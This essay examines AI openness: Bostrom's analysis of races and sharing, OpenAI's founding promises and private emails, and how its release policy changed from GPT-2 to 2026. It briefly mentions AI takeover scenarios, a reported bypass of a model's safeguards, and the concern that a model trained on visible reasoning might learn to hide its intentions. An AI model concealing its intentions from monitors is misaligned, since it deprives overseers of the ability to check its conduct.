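For the founders' plan to succeed, Bostrom writes, different developers would have to give their AIs different goals, and that difference would have to be enough for safety even if the designs were the same. The AIs would also have to be unable to seize control, alone or in a coalition. They would then compete for human customers and investors, much as companies do. But companies operate under a state that enforces the law. Without a state strong enough to police the AIs, Bostrom suggests, people might end up like the small principalities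 of seventeenth-century Europe, which hoped to stay safe by siding with the strongest powers.

Kapoor and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of shared flaws, arguing that open models may behave in more varied ways because users can customise them more freely than closed ones. When many applications depend on one model, they can all fail together, as when the Meltdown and Spectre attacks threatened huge numbers of computers because so many used Intel and ARM processors.

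The two views are less opposed than they look because they make different comparisons. Bostrom compares developers who share code with developers who invent everything separately, while Kapoor and colleagues compare many altered copies of a model with many applications that use the same one. Altered copies can still inherit a flaw from the original. Separate development doesn't guarantee variety either, since attacks that researchers built on two open models also worked on closed ones.

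The founders' claim has more support in a modest version, in which people use AI to defend themselves against other people's AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Google has built language models into its tools for testing open-source software, which helps it find flaws before attackers do. But people direct these systems, so the example isn't evidence that AIs would restrain one that had escaped human control.

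### Open models as a check on power today

Current defenders of open models mostly worry about the power that companies and governments already have. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer of a closed model alone decides what it will and won't do for its users, although people increasingly rely on such models for information and communication. Anyone who has an open model's weights can set different limits.

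The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes how Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but let only selected companies use it, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version with extra safeguards that passed risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic told users when this happened, except when a request looked like an attempt at distillation. Researchers objected, and within two days Anthropic apologised and made those cases visible too.

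The White House went further after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards on 12 June. It imposed export controls that covered all foreign nationals, and Anthropic pulled both models because the rule was so complicated to follow. Anyone running downloaded weights would have kept their model whatever Anthropic or the White House decided. This is the most practical advantage of open models as a check on power.

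Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, was less troubled by the hidden safeguard than by Anthropic's assumption that it had the right to make the decision. The Stimson Center's article is less critical and concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly against *nonproliferation*, meaning policies that limit how many parties can obtain powerful AI. They argue that such policies concentrate the market and create single points of failure, so that one leak or one cheaper training method could undo them. In their 2026 essay they add that open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so restrictions delay access only briefly. To enforce the restrictions fully, governments would have to control which models companies may release and perhaps what researchers may publish. Narayanan and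 Kapoor prefer *resilience*, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source.

They acknowledge that promoting open models could make a superintelligence harder to control if one ever appeared. They consider catastrophic loss of control speculative, and advise policymakers to support open models cautiously while preparing to change course. But changing course would help only with later models because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, releasing a model's weights is irreversible. Their disagreement with Bostrom is thus mainly about how likely uncontrollable AI is. The risk analysis by Kapoor and colleagues can't settle that question because it explicitly excludes AI takeover.

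Open models may also help a small group seize power. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that once open models have abilities like Mythos's, a smaller group will be able to disrupt important digital infrastructure at a critical moment. Musk's argument works best when a capability is as useful for protection as for attack, because giving it to everyone then leaves nobody with an advantage. If it helps attackers more, sharing it means more groups could attempt a coup.

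Some proposals try to limit the danger without leaving the decision to a few companies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open models, without other measures, moves the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern. It recommends international oversight of computing hardware, partly modelled on nuclear inspections. Kapoor and Narayanan are more doubtful of the nuclear comparison because they think AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. If hardware oversight worked, it would give governments more control over AI, which suits people who trust existing governments more than AI companies. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to bring frontier AI under national-security control in any case, and wants security measures that distribute some of the power.

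In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests spreading ownership of the companies developing artificial general intelligence. These companies would encourage investment from many countries and operate under stronger corporate governance and a framework set by government. People around the world could then profit from advanced AI without the companies having to publish their code or weights. But shares go to those who can afford them, and owning a few gives someone very little say in how a company uses its AI.

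## OpenAI's founding promise and openness that can be withdrawn

Musk and Altman told journalists that as many people as possible should have AI, but OpenAI promised much less. In private, the founders had already discussed keeping some technology back. Bostrom's paper explains that if a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, others can infer little from its current openness about what it will do once its AI is powerful.

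### The launch statement

OpenAI (2015) announced itself on 11 December 2015 in a short statement by its research director, Ilya Sutskever, and its chief technology officer, Greg Brockman. The commitments that bear on openness take up only a few phrases:

| Subject | Wording | What OpenAI took on |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Researchers "will be strongly encouraged to publish their work" | To encourage its staff, who could still decline |
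| Code | "whether as papers, blog posts, or code" | Nothing definite, since a paper would do instead |
| Patents | "our patents (if any) will be shared with the world" | To share any patents, on terms it left open |
| Collaboration | "We'll freely collaborate with others across many institutions" | To work with outsiders, but with no named partner or project |
| Benefits | AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" | Nothing definite, since this is a belief about AI in general |

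The promise about patents is the firmest, but a company that never applies for a patent can keep it without revealing anything. OpenAI's promises do not amount to openness in Bostrom's sense, because it did not commit to releasing its code. It did not mention data, safety techniques or the capabilities of its systems. It also made no exception for dangerous technology, although it acknowledged that human-level AI could do enormous damage.

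The press made the promise sound firmer. Steven Levy wrote in *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over* that OpenAI "vows to make its results public and its patents royalty-free" (quoted by the blogger pbokelly, 2015), leaving out the original qualifiers "encouraged" and "if any".

The same difference appears in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which was signed three days before the launch and is attached to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that OpenAI filed with the state of California. In the certificate, OpenAI states without conditions that the technology "will benefit the public", but it includes two conditions when it states that it "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

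OpenAI made the strongest version of its promise of openness in September 2016, when it applied for exemption from US federal income tax. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* quotes the application, in which OpenAI called regular sharing of its research with the public "central to the mission". OpenAI said it would release software under open-source licences and had no plans to help develop commercial products, but that it intended to keep ownership of its intellectual property. Keeping ownership didn't contradict the promise, since an owner can license its work to everyone, but it also allowed OpenAI to decide not to license later work.

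### What the founders wrote to each other

Musk later sued OpenAI, and many of the founders' emails became public through the lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them in chronological order.

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He suggested a project whose technology "belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit", according to the court copy in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. A month later he sent a fuller plan, in which a foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it was unclear how to do that, five people would decide, and he proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other wealthy technology founders. They would also have "an ongoing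 conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", and Musk agreed to the whole plan.

On 20 November Altman proposed a formal rule that the board would have to consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. Both the bylaws and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. OpenAI (2024) published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Musk's reply criticised the proposed corporate structure and did not mention the rule. The bylaws OpenAI adopted on 4 January 2016 do not contain the rule. They put the board in charge of all the company's activities, so the directors could have blocked a release, but the bylaws did not require anyone to ask them first.

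The founders also toned down the launch statement while drafting it. In his version of 8 December, Musk described the company's underlying philosophy as spreading AI technology as broadly as possible. An hour later, Altman sent back a version that described this as something the company could focus on. In the published text, the founders say only that they believe AI should be broadly distributed, and no longer say that OpenAI will distribute it.

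Three weeks after the launch, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind wrote to Musk. The archive's copy leaves out Hassabis's name, but Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces a court copy that includes it. Hassabis had noticed that Musk, Altman and others at OpenAI were praising the open-sourcing of AI in many interviews. He warned that open-sourcing would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger, and he linked to Alexander's essay. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders.

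Sutskever answered within an hour. He summarised Alexander's scenario and concluded that OpenAI should become less open as AI came nearer. He wrote that the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

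In March 2016 a fact checker at Wired asked Brockman whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman drafted an answer and sent it to Musk. He wrote that giving research away seemed best for the time being, but that later it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. In every case, he wrote, OpenAI would give away "all the benefits of all of our research". Musk thought this sounded good. Brockman took the same position as Sutskever, but he was writing for outsiders and did not mention recruitment.

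### Sharing the science and sharing the benefits

Sutskever and Brockman used "open" in a different sense from most people who heard the company's name. A developer shares the science by publishing its methods and code, and shares the benefits by letting other people use what it has built or giving them some of the money it earns. It can do either without the other. A laboratory could publish the complete design of an AI that discovers drugs, but most people may gain little if only three companies can afford to run it. Another laboratory could keep its design secret and give the drugs away.

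OpenAI has since defended itself with the second sense. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) quotes Sutskever's email to show that Musk knew the mission did not require open-sourcing artificial general intelligence (AGI). The quotation in the main text stops just before the remark about recruitment. OpenAI's example of sharing the benefits is the free version of its AI, which it says hundreds of millions of people use every day.

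Free access is a real benefit, but "all the benefits" could mean much more, including a share of the profits or a say in how OpenAI uses its most powerful systems. The difference is largest for superintelligence, because its owner could acquire most of the world's wealth while other people get only a free assistant.

A promise to share benefits is also harder to check. In 2016 outsiders could see whether OpenAI was publishing papers, but not whether it would share the benefits of an AI that didn't exist yet. Its publications were therefore some of the best evidence they had about its intentions. But a selfish laboratory might publish the same papers as a generous one, because, as Bostrom notes, a laboratory that wants to hire talented researchers has a motive for openness that is "quite independent of any altruistic concern".

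### Why openness that can end is a weak commitment

Bostrom argues that early research will have spread by the final stage of the race anyway. A project might therefore publish while superintelligence is far off, enjoy the near-term benefits, and stop publishing before its openness makes the race dangerous. Sutskever had proposed something similar in January 2016, a few months before the first version of Bostrom's paper came out as a technical report.

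Bostrom then points out a drawback that Sutskever's email leaves out. One of the main reasons for wanting openness is that it might prevent a small group from monopolising advanced AI, but that danger is greatest late in the race, when the project plans to close. Openness that a developer can reverse "cannot serve as a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI". Bostrom still thinks people who oppose openness at the late stages might support it early on, because its drawbacks are smaller then. So he accepts opening early and closing later, but only for the near-term benefits.

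The race model that Bostrom built with Armstrong and Shulman can show how much credibility is worth. When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is at most its lead divided by the follower's enmity. Suppose OpenAI leads a rival by 0.3:

| What the rival expects if OpenAI wins | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 70% |
| Half the value of winning, promised and certain | 0.5 | 40% |
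| Half the value of winning, with an even chance that OpenAI keeps its word | 0.75 | 60% |

A promise that the rival only half believes achieves only a third of the reduction in risk. These numbers are artificial, like the others in the model, but they show why a developer that really means to share can gain by making its promise binding.

Openness can also become hard to reverse, which Bostrom calls lock-in. Researchers might come to regard sharing as a norm, or developers might make commitments they can't easily get out of. At least some parts of advanced AI would then be more likely to be free, even if others, such as computing power, remained private property. Bostrom sees harm in this because it would keep the race close in the long run and perhaps make it faster. But he thinks it could also create goodwill, because developers who are sure of a share in the benefits have less reason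 to race and more reason to cooperate.

A developer that can withdraw its openness seems to give rivals little reason to trust it, but one that can't may have to give away its lead just when it needs time for safety work. Because "open" can mean sharing the benefits or sharing the science, a developer might avoid both problems by binding itself to share the benefits while staying free to withhold the science. Bostrom's proposals suggest a similar approach, since companies that own stock in one another can share gains without sharing code. OpenAI's founders wanted the freedom to withhold the science, but they did much less to bind themselves to share the benefits.

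In a footnote, Bostrom raises the possibility that it is easier to go from closed to open than the other way round. If so, a project that starts out open gives up a valuable option. The claim is plainly true of information, because a laboratory can publish a secret algorithm at any time but can't make the world forget a published one. It is less clear for a company's policy. A closed company may come to depend on the profits that secrecy brings, which would make opening up painful, whereas OpenAI could stop publishing new work whenever its leaders chose. If its early research was as harmless as the founders believed, they lost little by being unable to take it back.

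Sutskever and Brockman later used much the same reasoning against Musk. In September 2017 the founders were negotiating over a new company, and Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI. Sutskever and Brockman replied, in an email reproduced by Internal Tech Emails, that the proposed structure would allow him to end up with absolute control, and that they feared he would keep it "despite current intent to the contrary". They were right not to treat a stated intention as a safeguard, and outsiders had the same reason to be cautious about OpenAI's stated intention to share.

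### What others could reasonably rely on

A rival could rely on the papers and code that OpenAI had already published. Under most open-source licences, it could keep using the code even if OpenAI later stopped releasing any. But it had no good reason to plan around papers that OpenAI might publish in five years' time.

The launch also created little goodwill between OpenAI and its main rival, DeepMind. On the day of the announcement, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make massive counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI. In February 2016 Musk wrote to Brockman that without the best people in the world they would "get whipped by Deepmind". Brockman had hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and shift the discussion towards humanity winning, but the founders were soon thinking like competitors. This doesn't refute Bostrom's claim about goodwill, which concerns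 developers who believe they will share fully in the benefits. OpenAI had given DeepMind little reason to believe that.

Donors had somewhat more protection. Under the certificate, OpenAI's property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes, and none of its income or assets may go to the private benefit of any person. A donor could therefore reasonably expect OpenAI to use the money for the public good, but had less reason to expect it to publish everything, given the words "seek to" and "when applicable". Under the bylaws, OpenAI kept complete control over how it used contributions unless the board decided otherwise in a particular case. The directors were the only members, and only members could amend the bylaws, so a donor without a seat on the board had no vote.

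Musk's position was unusual because he was both a donor and a founder. He gave 38 million dollars over several years, and Sarah Eddy, a lawyer on OpenAI's side, told the court that the money came with no conditions, according to Michigan Public (2026). The jury found that he had sued too late and did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), so it left open whether the founding promises were binding. His "Yup" makes it hard to argue that he expected OpenAI to share its science forever, but it has less bearing on whether he expected the company to remain a charity.

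The first researchers could more plausibly claim to have relied on the public message. Brockman's standard offer email told recruits that they would also receive an agreement covering confidential information and inventions. Such agreements are common, but under this one a researcher might have had no right to publish against the company's wishes.

OpenAI gave outsiders a clearer warning later, on a mission page from about 2017. It wrote, "We will not keep information private for private benefit", but added that in the long term it expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". Readers could not assume that openness was permanent, but they could expect OpenAI to have a safety reason for any secrecy. That commitment was stricter than anything the launch statement said about publication. In the form it filed that August, OpenAI also told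 California that it wanted to share its "plans and capabilities" openly, which a company can do without publishing any code.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had more than OpenAI's public statements to rely on. In March 2017 it recommended 30 million dollars for OpenAI over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). As part of the arrangement, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other director. Under the bylaws, a director could vote on any amendment. The board could have as many as seven directors, so one seat gave Open Philanthropy no veto, but it gave far more influence than other readers of the launch statement had.

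### What would have made the promise binding

To bind itself, OpenAI would have had to specify what it owed and to whom, and make the promise hard to change without the recipients' agreement. It could have signed contracts guaranteeing other laboratories a fixed share each of any profits above a very high level. Bostrom also suggested cross-holdings of stock, but only OpenAI could have held stakes in the others, because the certificate barred it from having stock of its own. OpenAI could also have licensed its future patents to everyone in advance, so that a later board couldn't withdraw the permission.

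Altman's rule on dangerous releases required consent to release a technology but not to withhold one, and the directors could have repealed it by majority vote. If secrecy had also required a recorded decision that a technology was dangerous, OpenAI would have found it harder to keep something back for commercial reasons and call it safety. A stronger rule would have required an outsider to agree that the danger was real. Bostrom suggests in a footnote that developers might appoint a trusted neutral party to monitor their progress, help them coordinate at important moments and perhaps settle disputes. Such a party could also have judged claims that secrecy was necessary for safety.

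Public officials can already enforce part of what OpenAI promised. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* reminds the attorneys general of California and Delaware that they can protect OpenAI's charitable purpose on behalf of the public. This power is more useful for enforcing the promise of public benefit than the promise of openness, because it would be difficult to prove that OpenAI had failed to "seek to" open-source its technology "when applicable".

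In October 2025 OpenAI made a more enforceable promise in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). Under one of its terms, the board of OpenAI's for-profit company must consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders, when it decides questions of safety and security. Lawyers could still argue over what the mission requires. But the duty is in the company's certificate, it applies to identifiable people, and OpenAI has acknowledged it in writing to an official who can go to court.

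If Bostrom is right about races, a binding promise to publish all code would have been a mistake, because OpenAI would have had to release even its most dangerous work. The founders therefore had a good reason to keep some freedom over which research to share, but that reason doesn't explain why they left the promise about benefits so vague.

### Safety policy or recruitment message

On a favourable reading, the emails record a considered safety policy. Six months before the launch, Altman wanted to discuss what to open-source, and three weeks before it he proposed a check on dangerous releases. When Hassabis raised Alexander's argument, Sutskever took it seriously. Brockman was ready to tell Wired that OpenAI might withhold dangerous technology, and OpenAI later said so publicly on its mission page. Bostrom, who had no company to promote, independently thought that opening early and closing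 later could make sense.

On a less favourable reading, openness was mainly a way to hire people. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". Brockman cared most that the message appealed to researchers, especially those OpenAI wanted to hire. OpenAI needed to offer them something besides money. It first offered its founding team salaries of 175,000 dollars and raised them by 100,000 the day after the launch, but one member, Wojciech Zaremba, had a verbal offer of about 1.25 million dollars a year from Facebook's AI laboratory. Recruitment is also the only reason Sutskever gives in his email for continuing to share everything.

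These readings are compatible, because recruitment explains much of why OpenAI would begin by sharing its science, and safety is the reason Sutskever gave for stopping later. A company can have a selfish reason for a policy that is also good for the world. The more serious criticism is that the founders did not say at the launch that they expected to become less open. They knew the public message would influence where researchers worked, and they left out a qualification that Altman had already put in writing. Eight months after Sutskever's email, OpenAI told the tax authorities that sharing its research was central to its mission.

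There is also little evidence of a considered policy. Sutskever wrote his reply in under an hour, and Musk's agreement was a single word. None of the founders' emails from 2015 and early 2016 explains how OpenAI would recognise the right time to close or who would judge whether a technology was too dangerous to share. Bostrom doesn't explain how to recognise "the appropriate time" either, but he was writing a general analysis, while the founders were running a company. Without a test agreed in advance, they could close for commercial reasons while sincerely believing they were doing it for safety.

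OpenAI's later conduct can help separate these motives. If safety was the main reason for closing, we would expect the company to have withheld the work most dangerous in other people's hands and kept publishing the rest, especially its safety techniques. If openness was mainly useful for hiring, we would expect it to have faded once OpenAI could attract people with money and prestige, or once its research became valuable to competitors, whether or not that research was dangerous.

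## How OpenAI became less open, 2018–2026

OpenAI said publicly in 2018 that it expected to publish less, and over the next eight years it did. At first it gave safety as its only reason, but later it also cited money and competition. In 2025 it became more open again in some respects.

### The Charter and GPT-2

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a page of principles to guide it through the development of AGI, which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its research, but expected "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

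In the Charter, OpenAI said it expected to need substantial resources and believed it had to be at the cutting edge to influence AI's effect on society, but it didn't give competition or money as reasons to publish less. It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

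The first major test of OpenAI's openness came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI published a research paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI wrote that it was withholding the trained model because of concern about malicious uses, such as fake news, spam and impersonation.

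In May OpenAI began to call this a staged release. According to MIT Technology Review, the February model was 8 percent of the full model's size and the next was about a quarter of it. Meanwhile, selected research institutions studied the full model. OpenAI released a half-size version in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Other developers had released larger models by then, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release to learn from.

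OpenAI's follow-up reports found that GPT-2 could mislead people. In a survey by Cornell researchers, 72 percent of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector correctly identified the full model's text about 95 percent of the time. But if only one article in a hundred were machine-written and the detector misclassified about 5 percent of each kind, about five in six of the articles it flagged would be human-written.

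By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had found people discussing misuse online, but it could not see what well-funded groups were doing in private. The lack of evidence doesn't show whether the caution worked or was unnecessary. But the smaller models had been public for months, so if the danger had been great, some sign would probably have appeared.

Withholding GPT-2 did little to protect a commercial advantage. OpenAI had no product based on the model, and its paper gave enough detail for competitors to build their own. More than five groups told OpenAI that they had done so. Two recent graduates of Brown University published a close copy in August 2019, using about $50,000 of cloud computing. Others followed OpenAI's example for a time. According to OpenAI's six-month review, Hugging Face had decided against releasing a large GPT-2 model of its own, and a team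 from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had held back the large versions of a similar model called GROVER.

### The for-profit arm and GPT-3

A month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the non-profit. It said it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, more than it could expect from donations. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and had invested more than $13 billion by 2024, according to The Fletcher School. In return it would receive a share of future profits, capped at 100 times its initial investment, but no seat on the non-profit's board.

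The new structure gave OpenAI a financial reason to share less of its technology, though it did not itself make anything secret. OpenAI now owed investors a return. It said it intended to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it, and licences are hard to sell for technology that has already been given away.

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a detailed paper in May 2020, including its 175 billion parameters and the mix of text it was trained on. But it never began a staged release of the weights. In June it offered access through an API instead. OpenAI said that selling access would help pay for research, that few people outside big companies could have run such a large model, and that it could cut off customers who misused the model but could not take back published weights.

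The safety reason is serious, and is essentially Shevlane's argument for letting people use a model without giving them the model file. In September, however, OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3, which included access to the underlying model. Exclusivity protects the value of Microsoft's investment. If safety had been the only concern, OpenAI might have chosen recipients by how carefully they would handle the model, as it had with GPT-2's research partners.

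By 2022 OpenAI was withholding the weights of its leading language models, but it still gave away models in other fields. That year it released the weights of Whisper, which turns speech into text, under a licence that allows almost any use.

### GPT-4 and Sutskever's remarks

OpenAI stopped sharing the science as well when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The technical report is about a hundred pages long, much of it on test results and risks, but it omits the model's size and design, the hardware and amount of computing used, and how OpenAI assembled the data and trained the model. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models as its reasons. It planned to give more details to outside parties who could advise on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of transparency.

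Ilya Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was at that point a more important reason for secrecy than safety, although he expected that to change. He said many companies wanted to build something like GPT-4. Asked about OpenAI's earlier practice of sharing its research, he said "we were wrong". He argued that open-sourcing AGI makes no sense if it will one day be extremely powerful, and he thought this would be obvious to everyone within a few years.

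He was less surprised by this conclusion than the words suggest, since he had told his co-founders in January 2016 that it would be fine not to share the science later. But he had not told them that competition would be the main reason. OpenAI had also promised, on its mission page of about 2017, not to keep information private for private benefit. It could argue that staying ahead serves its mission, so the benefit isn't private, but the promise would then rule out very little, because a company could defend almost any trade secret that way.

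OpenAI's next step was more openly commercial. When it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. Its stated reasons for hiding the full text included competitive advantage, user experience and its wish to monitor the reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. The last is a real safety consideration, because a model trained to produce reasoning fit for customers to read might learn to hide its intentions. That is a reason to leave the reasoning untrained, but OpenAI could still have let outside safety researchers see it.

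### The open-weight models of 2025

Eleven days after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Altman was asked on Reddit whether OpenAI would consider releasing model weights. He answered that he personally thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and it wasn't the company's highest priority. He also said that OpenAI would have a smaller lead than in earlier years.

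OpenAI announced in March 2025 that it would release an open-weight language model, its first since GPT-2. Altman postponed the release in July to allow more safety tests. On 5 August OpenAI published two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

| Part of the gpt-oss models | Released? |
|---|---|
| Weights, under a licence that permits commercial use | Yes |
| Code for running the models | Yes |
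| Description of the models' design and size | Yes |
| The models' full reasoning | Yes |
| Results of safety tests | Yes |
| Training data | No |
| Training code and full training method | No |

To test the larger model for an open release, OpenAI fine-tuned a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. It concluded that even this copy did not reach the level its own safety rules class as high risk.

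OpenAI said the larger model came close to o4-mini, a small closed model from April, on tests of reasoning. Two days later it released GPT-5, a stronger model, without its weights. OpenAI had therefore given away neither its most dangerous system nor its most valuable one, so its choice of model is weak evidence of its motive. The timing is better evidence. Closed models had become more capable since 2023, which was a safety reason for more caution. But Chinese developers had begun to win users with free weights, and OpenAI said it wanted people to have an American alternative.

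### OpenAI's practice in late 2026

OpenAI still sells its best models and keeps their weights private. In early December 2026, OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models, offered 59 OpenAI models, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI and Anthropic issue joint statement on cryptography weaknesses* (2026). The cheapest was gpt-oss-20b, whose weights are open. The newest, GPT-6.2 Sol Pro, was closed and cost about 67 times as much per word of input.

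OpenAI now shares much more of what its models discover. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* contained proofs, certificates that let a computer check each one, and a model's account of how it had reached them. An internal version of OpenAI's next major model found the proofs, using computing that would have cost customers roughly 2,000 dollars. Early in October, OpenAI put another 377 mathematical results on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Pearl's *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (2026).

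Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced three larger discoveries. The first is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves can focus. This proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The second is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain computing problems must take to solve. The third is a proof that quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together, exists as a consistent mathematical object.

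OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand them. Each field chose its own way to release the work. The physicists decided to hold back the AI's manuscript and write up the result themselves. OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of shepherds influenced who got involved first and who knew more than others.

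A competitor could not learn how to build the model from any of this. A published proof is fully open, since anyone can check it and build on it, but it reveals little about OpenAI beyond what its systems can do. Pearl reports that an advisory group that had worked with OpenAI objected to this imbalance because a private company was achieving breakthroughs with models that nobody outside it could use.

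On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries.

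Neither company named the affected systems. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who mentioned having had a briefing, advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography could be at risk. Those two methods secure web traffic, online banking and card payments. Newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. On 2 December, the National Security Agency called for national security systems to move to these standards immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

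The details are secret because an attacker could use them now. The secrecy could end as organisations replace the vulnerable systems, which will make the details less useful to attackers. On 30 November, Anthropic also published other AI discoveries, about the lattice mathematics behind some post-quantum systems. An attack based on those would need an astronomically large quantum computer. At least in Anthropic's case, the decision about what to publish seems to have depended on how dangerous the finding was.

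*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She argues that people can trust a cryptographic system only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that mathematical discoveries may not stay within one country or a few laboratories. If American companies stopped looking for weaknesses, an adversary might find the same ones and tell no one. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

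The companies cited her in their statement, but her reasoning also implies that secrecy can only delay others from finding the weaknesses, particularly now that everyone knows they exist. Secrecy also has a drawback she would recognise, since outside cryptographers can't examine the weaknesses or look for related ones until they see the details.

OpenAI has also begun to give outsiders a closer view of its safety work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from a secure site inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest and on when the assessors may publish. The assessors can learn much more than readers of the GPT-4 report could, but OpenAI selects them.

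### The restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

OpenAI's corporate structure changed again while its release policy was loosening. In late 2024 investors put in 6.6 billion dollars that would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business without a cap on profits, according to The Fletcher School. That December, OpenAI proposed that a new for-profit company run everything while the non-profit did charitable work in fields such as health and education. After the attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened, the non-profit kept control of the company. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the plan, still had objections to the final version of October 2025 but considered it a substantial improvement.

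The non-profit now holds only about a quarter of the shares, and investors' profits have no cap. Trade secrets are therefore worth more to the shareholders than under the 2019 arrangement. OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement in a tax filing released in November 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that the word had been in every earlier filing. One word in a tax form is weak evidence of OpenAI's conduct, but the change alarmed some scholars of non-profit accountability.

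Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024. Openness was central to that complaint. He alleged a founding agreement under which OpenAI would be a non-profit and would open-source its technology unless safety required otherwise. He said that keeping GPT-4 secret was a commercial decision that broke this agreement. He withdrew the case in June and filed another in federal court in August.

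By the time of the trial in spring 2026, two main claims remained. Musk alleged that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, a legal duty to use donated money for a stated charitable purpose, and that Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves. He still argued that OpenAI had been founded as an open, non-profit research organisation (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the trial was mainly about the charity and the money. He wanted up to $150 billion returned to OpenAI's non-profit foundation, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit company dismantled (WNYC, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*).

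Musk's lawyer told the jury that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity". OpenAI's lawyer answered that Musk hadn't got his way at OpenAI and sued only after founding a competitor, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. OpenAI also presented evidence that Musk had supported commercial structures while he was involved. It defended its restructuring on grounds of money and competition rather than safety. It argued that it had to restructure to compete in an expensive race with Google DeepMind, The Decoder (2026) reports.

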